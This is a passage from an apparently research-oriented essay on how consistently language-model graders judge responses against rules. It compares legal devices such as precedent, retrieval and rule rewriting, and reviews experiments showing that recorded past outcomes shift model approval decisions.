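| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 48.1% and 35.5% | 12.6% | 32.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.1% and 36.5% | 11.6% | 27.6% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5% and 36.5% | 1.0% | 23.2% |

The third column is Fischman's minimum, the difference between two adjudicators' averages. Gemini and o3 disagreed about nearly a quarter of the responses even though their averages were almost the same, so most of the disagreement is pattern or occasion noise. Kappa for the three graders together was 0.42.

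After checking examples, Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreements came from different readings of the document rather than oversights. In one example, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 accepted the response because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. In another example, a model gave a simplified example of how a bank might assess loans. Claude accepted the response, but o3 rejected it because it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice.

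The researchers wrote the requests to force a choice between two values, so graders would probably agree more often on ordinary requests. People also find the Model Spec hard to apply. In *SpecEval* (2025), three people labelled 60 responses, and model graders agreed with these people at least as well as the people agreed with one another.

Newer graders still differ. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, had three graders from different companies score the same stored responses against rules from regulations, company policies and both AI companies' documents. One grader found that GPT-4o broke 22.5% of the strict Model Spec rules that applied to it, while the other two found 35.0% and 42.5%. The graders ranked the tested models in almost the same order, which is reassuring for someone choosing between models. But training depends more on individual verdicts. Agreement on those ranged from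 84% for responses by Claude models to 64% for responses by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The weaker models gave more borderline responses, where graders are most likely to differ.

### What each device copies from law

A developer can put worked examples in the grader's instructions. These resemble the guiding cases that China's Supreme People's Court selects, since someone in authority chooses them in advance. The developer can explain each example and later replace it, much as a court can give reasons for a decision and later overrule it. But the grader gets the same examples for every case, whether or not they are relevant.

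The Model Spec includes such examples, which settle some questions its rules leave open. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, divided the document into 405 rules and had a language model look for contradictions. They supplied each rule's examples and exceptions, because these resolve many apparent conflicts. The model reported 13 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five. One arises when a user asks for comments on code that contains a syntax error. One rule requires the model to leave alone anything the user did not ask it to change, and another requires it to produce code that runs. A grader could reject either response, and making graders more consistent would not remove the contradiction.

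Retrieval is closer to a lawyer's search for precedent. A program looks through a store of past decisions and gives the grader those most similar to the new case. The store often records the facts and the outcome but no reasons. Suppose a judge knew only that a hotel had to pay for a coat stolen from its cloakroom but not for one stolen from a chair. The judge would have to guess that the hotel was liable for the first coat because it had taken it for safekeeping. A simple store also has no hierarchy of courts, so a mistaken decision stays in use until someone corrects or removes it.

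Developers can also write down an interpretation after graders disagree, much as an agency clarifies a vague regulation. The interpretation can settle many cases at once, but it usually leaves out the facts of the cases that prompted it, so a later grader can't use those facts to judge whether a new case is different.

### Retrieved precedents against general rules

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested retrieval on two tasks. One was deciding whether to keep or remove comments in three communities on the discussion site Reddit. The other was rating how toxic social media posts were, on a scale from 1 to 5, as members of two groups of people would rate them. The method has three steps:

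1. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is similar for texts with similar meanings. It uses these to find the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
2. The model sees the past cases one at a time, with their outcomes, and marks each as a precedent or as not applicable. This copies the legal step of following or distinguishing a case.
3. The program derives the decision from the outcomes of the cases marked as precedents. The model cannot overrule them.

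Chen and Zhang compared this with giving the model only the written rules. They ran the same comparison with people.

| Group whose decisions the method had to match | Gain over rules, people | Gain over rules, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus forum | 23.3 points | 23.9 points |
| Games forum | 16.0 points | 32.9 points |
| "Am I the Asshole" forum | no clear difference | no clear difference |
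| People who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 points | 23.6 points |
| People who had been targets | 19.1 points | 20.8 points |

These large gains in accuracy appeared in four of the five groups. Chen and Zhang suggest that the fifth may be an exception because that forum's lenient moderators often let ambiguous comments stand.

Whether the decision had to follow the precedents seems to have mattered. The human participants also gave free verdicts, for which they looked at the past cases but did not have to follow them. In the four groups where binding precedents helped, these free verdicts were no more accurate than verdicts based on the rules. In the "Am I the Asshole" forum, by contrast, free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than verdicts based on the rules. Chen and Zhang did not test free verdicts with the language model because its prompt could not hold all the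 cases.

The stored decisions had an advantage that a developer's may lack, because they came from the same records of each group's decisions that the method was meant to match. A moderator's past removal was therefore correct by definition, and the stored decisions reflected local habits that the written rules left out. If a developer stores verdicts from a flawed grader, a model that follows them will reproduce the grader's flaws. Using precedents also took 15 model calls per case, while using the rules took one, so some of the gain may have come from averaging out occasion noise.

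*CyberJurors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a jury for disputes between online buyers and sellers and gives it a store of past verdicts. The simulated jury predicted the verdicts of real 17-person juries 9.48% more accurately than ordinary language models did. But the simulated jurors also examined the evidence in stages and discussed it, so the gain can't be attributed to the past verdicts alone.

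### Rewriting a rule until its interpreters agree

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used 56 rules adapted from an earlier version of Claude's Constitution. Five open models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them.

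He et al. tested a remedy that kept the rules unchanged but told all five models to interpret them in the same way. They wrote 12 sets of instructions based on methods that judges use to read statutes, ranging from narrow methods that follow a rule's literal words to broad ones that consider its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no such instructions. Many of the methods increased agreement on some rules, but only a few did so on others.

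Past decisions and written interpretations make verdicts more uniform without showing which reading is right. The same model reached opposite verdicts on many conversations under the narrow and broad methods. A developer could get consistent graders with either method, but the models trained with them could be quite different.

The other remedy changed the rules themselves:

1. One model judged the same conversations 12 times, once under each method of interpretation.
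2. The researchers picked conversations on which the 12 verdicts were closely split, with at least four on each side.
3. A second model saw a few of these conversations and proposed ten new wordings of the rule.
4. A program kept the wording that produced the least disagreement and repeated the process for up to ten rounds.

In one variant, they trained the second model with GRPO, rewarding it for agreement among the 12 verdicts and for staying close to the original text.

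They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all 12 verdicts agree, about 0.41 when one differs from the other eleven, and 1 when they split evenly. These are averages over 5,000 new conversations:

| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
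| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |

Disagreement almost vanished, but the rule about torture also became easier to satisfy. A response about cooking does nothing to oppose torture, so a literal reader might reject it under the original rule, but every reader would accept it under the new one. A response that described torture without condemning it would also pass more easily. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change in meaning for the versions shown here. He et al. nevertheless warn that their method does not guarantee what the author of a rule intended.

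A rule that nearly every response satisfies could also be useless for training, since a model learns nothing from a group of answers that all pass. He and colleagues did not report how often responses passed each version, so it is unclear whether this would happen. Their 12 interpreters were all the same model with different instructions, so separate models might still disagree about the new wording.

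### Changing only the recorded outcome

*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against relying on precedents. The researchers studied refund and claim requests rather than answers from a model in training, but the task is similar because a model applies written rules to a case and approves or denies it. They changed the facts and the recorded outcome of each past case separately.

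In one example, a customer asks the game shop Steam to refund a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours. An update has removed a feature the shop advertised. Under the paraphrased policy, customers can get a refund for any reason within 14 days if they have played for less than two hours, and other requests go to discretionary review. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved this request in one of six tries when given no past cases.

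The researchers then added three past cases that were nearly copies of the request, each with a change that counted against a refund. In one, the customer had bought the game 200 days earlier and played for 120 hours. DeepSeek approved the request in none of six tries when these cases were recorded as denials, and in all six when they were recorded as approvals. In one of those approvals, it cited the similar past cases as a reason.

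The main experiment used 65 requests under nine policies paraphrased from real ones. All were close calls, which DeepSeek had approved in one, two or three of four tries. Each request had three near-copies whose facts supported approval and three whose facts supported denial. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the new request:

| Outcome recorded for the past cases | Their facts supported approval | Their facts supported denial |
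|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Switching the recorded outcomes from denied to approved raised approvals by an average of 41.7 points (38.5 in one column and 44.9 in the other). The effect was 33 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. On a separate set of invented policies, it was 54 points for DeepSeek and 31 each for Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the effect from 55 points to 38.

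Past cases can make a grader both more consistent and less accurate. Without them, DeepSeek approved 55.1% of the requests, so two decisions on the same request could differ up to 49% of the time. When shown cases that deserved approval but were wrongly recorded as denials, it approved only 5.6%, so two decisions could differ at most 11% of the time. In training, wrong records like these would make a grader repeat the same errors instead of making errors that vary from one decision to the next.

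The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When no outcomes were recorded, the approval rate was 26 points lower with past cases that supported approval than with ones that supported denial. The model may have been distinguishing the new case from the past ones. For example, a customer who had played for three hours looks undeserving next to three who had played for less than two. Or strong cases may raise the model's standard for approval.

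Yao and colleagues checked whether the model was distinguishing cases correctly. If it was, the facts should have lowered approvals mainly for requests that deserved denial. Three human annotators reached a clear verdict on 39 requests. The facts lowered approvals by about 25 points on requests the annotators would have approved and by 23 points on those they would have denied, so comparing past and present cases moved some decisions away from the human answer.

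### Less similar cases and clearer requests

The recorded outcomes mattered much less when the past cases were less similar. In another run, DeepSeek saw near-copies of either the same request or a different request under the same policy. Switching the recorded outcomes changed approvals by 43 points with near-copies of the same request and by 9 points with near-copies of a different one. The effect of the facts shrank much less, from 29 points to 22.

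The danger depends on how many near-copies the store contains. In training, a model answers each question several times and often gives almost the same answer, so a store of the grader's earlier verdicts would include verdicts on many near-copies of the answers it grades next.

The effect also depends on whether the request is a close call. When the past cases came from another request, switching their outcomes moved approvals by about 4 points on requests that weren't close calls, which narrowly missed the researchers' standard for a clear finding. Switching them had no visible effect on requests that DeepSeek always denied. But near-copies seem able to change even settled decisions. Without past cases, Luna decided 45 of the requests the same way in all six tries, and switching the outcomes of near-copies still moved its approval rate on those requests by 27 points.

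Accurately recorded past cases may help where a case has one right answer. On 24 requests that required a single calculation, such as counting days against a deadline, DeepSeek was right 80% of the time on its own, 94% with correctly recorded past cases and 81% with wrongly recorded ones. With so few requests, the difference between correctly and wrongly recorded cases could be due to chance.

### Deciding the stored cases again

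One safeguard is to check past decisions before using them. Yao and colleagues built a store of past cases and reversed some of the recorded outcomes. DeepSeek or Haiku then decided each retrieved case again from its facts, without seeing the recorded outcome, and the new decision replaced the old one.

They had planned to count this as a success if it removed at least 70% of the shift in decisions that followed misleading outcomes. With a quarter of the records reversed at random, the estimated reduction was 31–50%, which could have been due to chance. Part of the problem was that the measure also counted the verifiers' own mistakes.

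A further analysis, which the researchers had not planned, counted only shifts in the direction of the reversed records and was more favourable. Without a verifier, decisions moved 18 points in that direction when the reversals were random and 40 points when they affected the cases most likely to be retrieved. With a verifier, the shift was at most 10 points. Removing the outcomes worked about as well against random reversals, but left a shift of 17 points in the other test. The test favoured DeepSeek as a verifier because DeepSeek had confirmed many of the original outcomes.

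Re-deciding every case also removes the duty to follow decisions that seem wrong, which Schauer considered the point of precedent. If the verifier replaces every decision it disagrees with, the store holds only the verifier's current opinions. Having a person review doubtful decisions and leave the rest in force might be closer to legal practice, but Yao and colleagues did not test human review.

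Graders that save their own findings for later have the same problem. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of graders that work in several steps, cites one such system as a warning. Tests that removed parts of the system suggested that its memory had limited benefit and could pass on errors.

### Swaps, repeated votes and panels

Showing two answers in both orders takes less work than building a store of precedents, and it removes position effects. It can't settle whether a curriculum without evolution is accurate, because that is a disagreement about what a rule means. Voting across repeated tries removes occasion noise but leaves the grader's usual reading of the rule in place. When the Steam cases were recorded as approvals, DeepSeek approved the request in all six tries, so a vote among them would only have made the result look more certain.

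A panel of different models can correct an error that only one grader makes. Suppose three graders are each wrong about 20% of answers. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10.4%. But if half of each grader's errors are on the same answers, the majority is wrong about 13.1%, and adding more graders cannot bring that below 10%. For the same reason, the panel of five graders did not correct the doubts they shared about former states.

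Giving every member of a panel the same past cases could make the weakness worse. The recorded outcomes moved DeepSeek, Luna and Haiku in the same direction by at least 30 points, so one wrong record might lead all three to the same wrong decision. Giving each grader its own store of cases would avoid this, but the graders would then share less of what could make them consistent.

How a panel counts votes also affects its severity. On the requests where OpenAI's models differed most, Zhang and colleagues measured how often all five models failed to comply with the Model Spec. The rate was 9.7% when a response failed by majority vote, and 49.4% when one grader's objection was enough. Developers set a threshold when they choose a voting rule, much as they do with a single grader.

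### Whether models follow precedent more strictly than judges

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o on a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the opposite was true of the judges. Law students who had taken the same test behaved like GPT-4o.

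Posner and Saran's blog post *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) describes their attempt to make the model decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It still followed precedent and dismissed the sympathetic facts as legally irrelevant.

In a 2026 lecture summarized in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described a second test, in which human judges and models decided which place's law should apply to a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error. Posner thinks the models' consistency may still be a weakness, because experienced judges may have good reasons to depart from a rule, and few people would want law students to replace them.

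These tests support the view that models can apply legal rules more uniformly than judges do. The evidence about precedent is narrower: it comes from one model and one invented appeal, and each version had only about eight of the 31 judges. It also does not show that a model will follow precedent for good reasons. The models in the refund experiment had instructions to apply the written criteria, but a bare record of approval or denial still changed their decisions. A model that strictly follows sound precedents may follow unsound ones for the same reason.

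### The missing test on trained models

All of these experiments measured verdicts. He and colleagues also used agreement among verdicts to train the model that rewrote their rules, but none of the experiments used a grader's verdicts to train the model being graded. There also seem to be no published training runs that compare the same grader with and without precedents. So even where precedents have a large effect on a grader, it is unknown how they affect a model trained with that grader.

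Precedents could make a model grader's verdicts better or worse. Yue and Vance showed that twelve wrong rejections could teach a model to stop naming the capitals of former states. A precedent accepting "Rome" for the Roman Republic might have corrected the grader's verdicts on the other eleven answers, but one rejecting it might have made them worse.

A developer also can't predict the result from the average change in verdicts. An equal rise in the scores of all eight answers to a question would leave their advantages unchanged. But suppose all eight answers are wrong, and two of them closely resemble a wrong answer that the store records as accepted. If the grader accepts those two and rejects the rest, each of the two gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as each of the two right answers got from a perfect grader in the earlier example.
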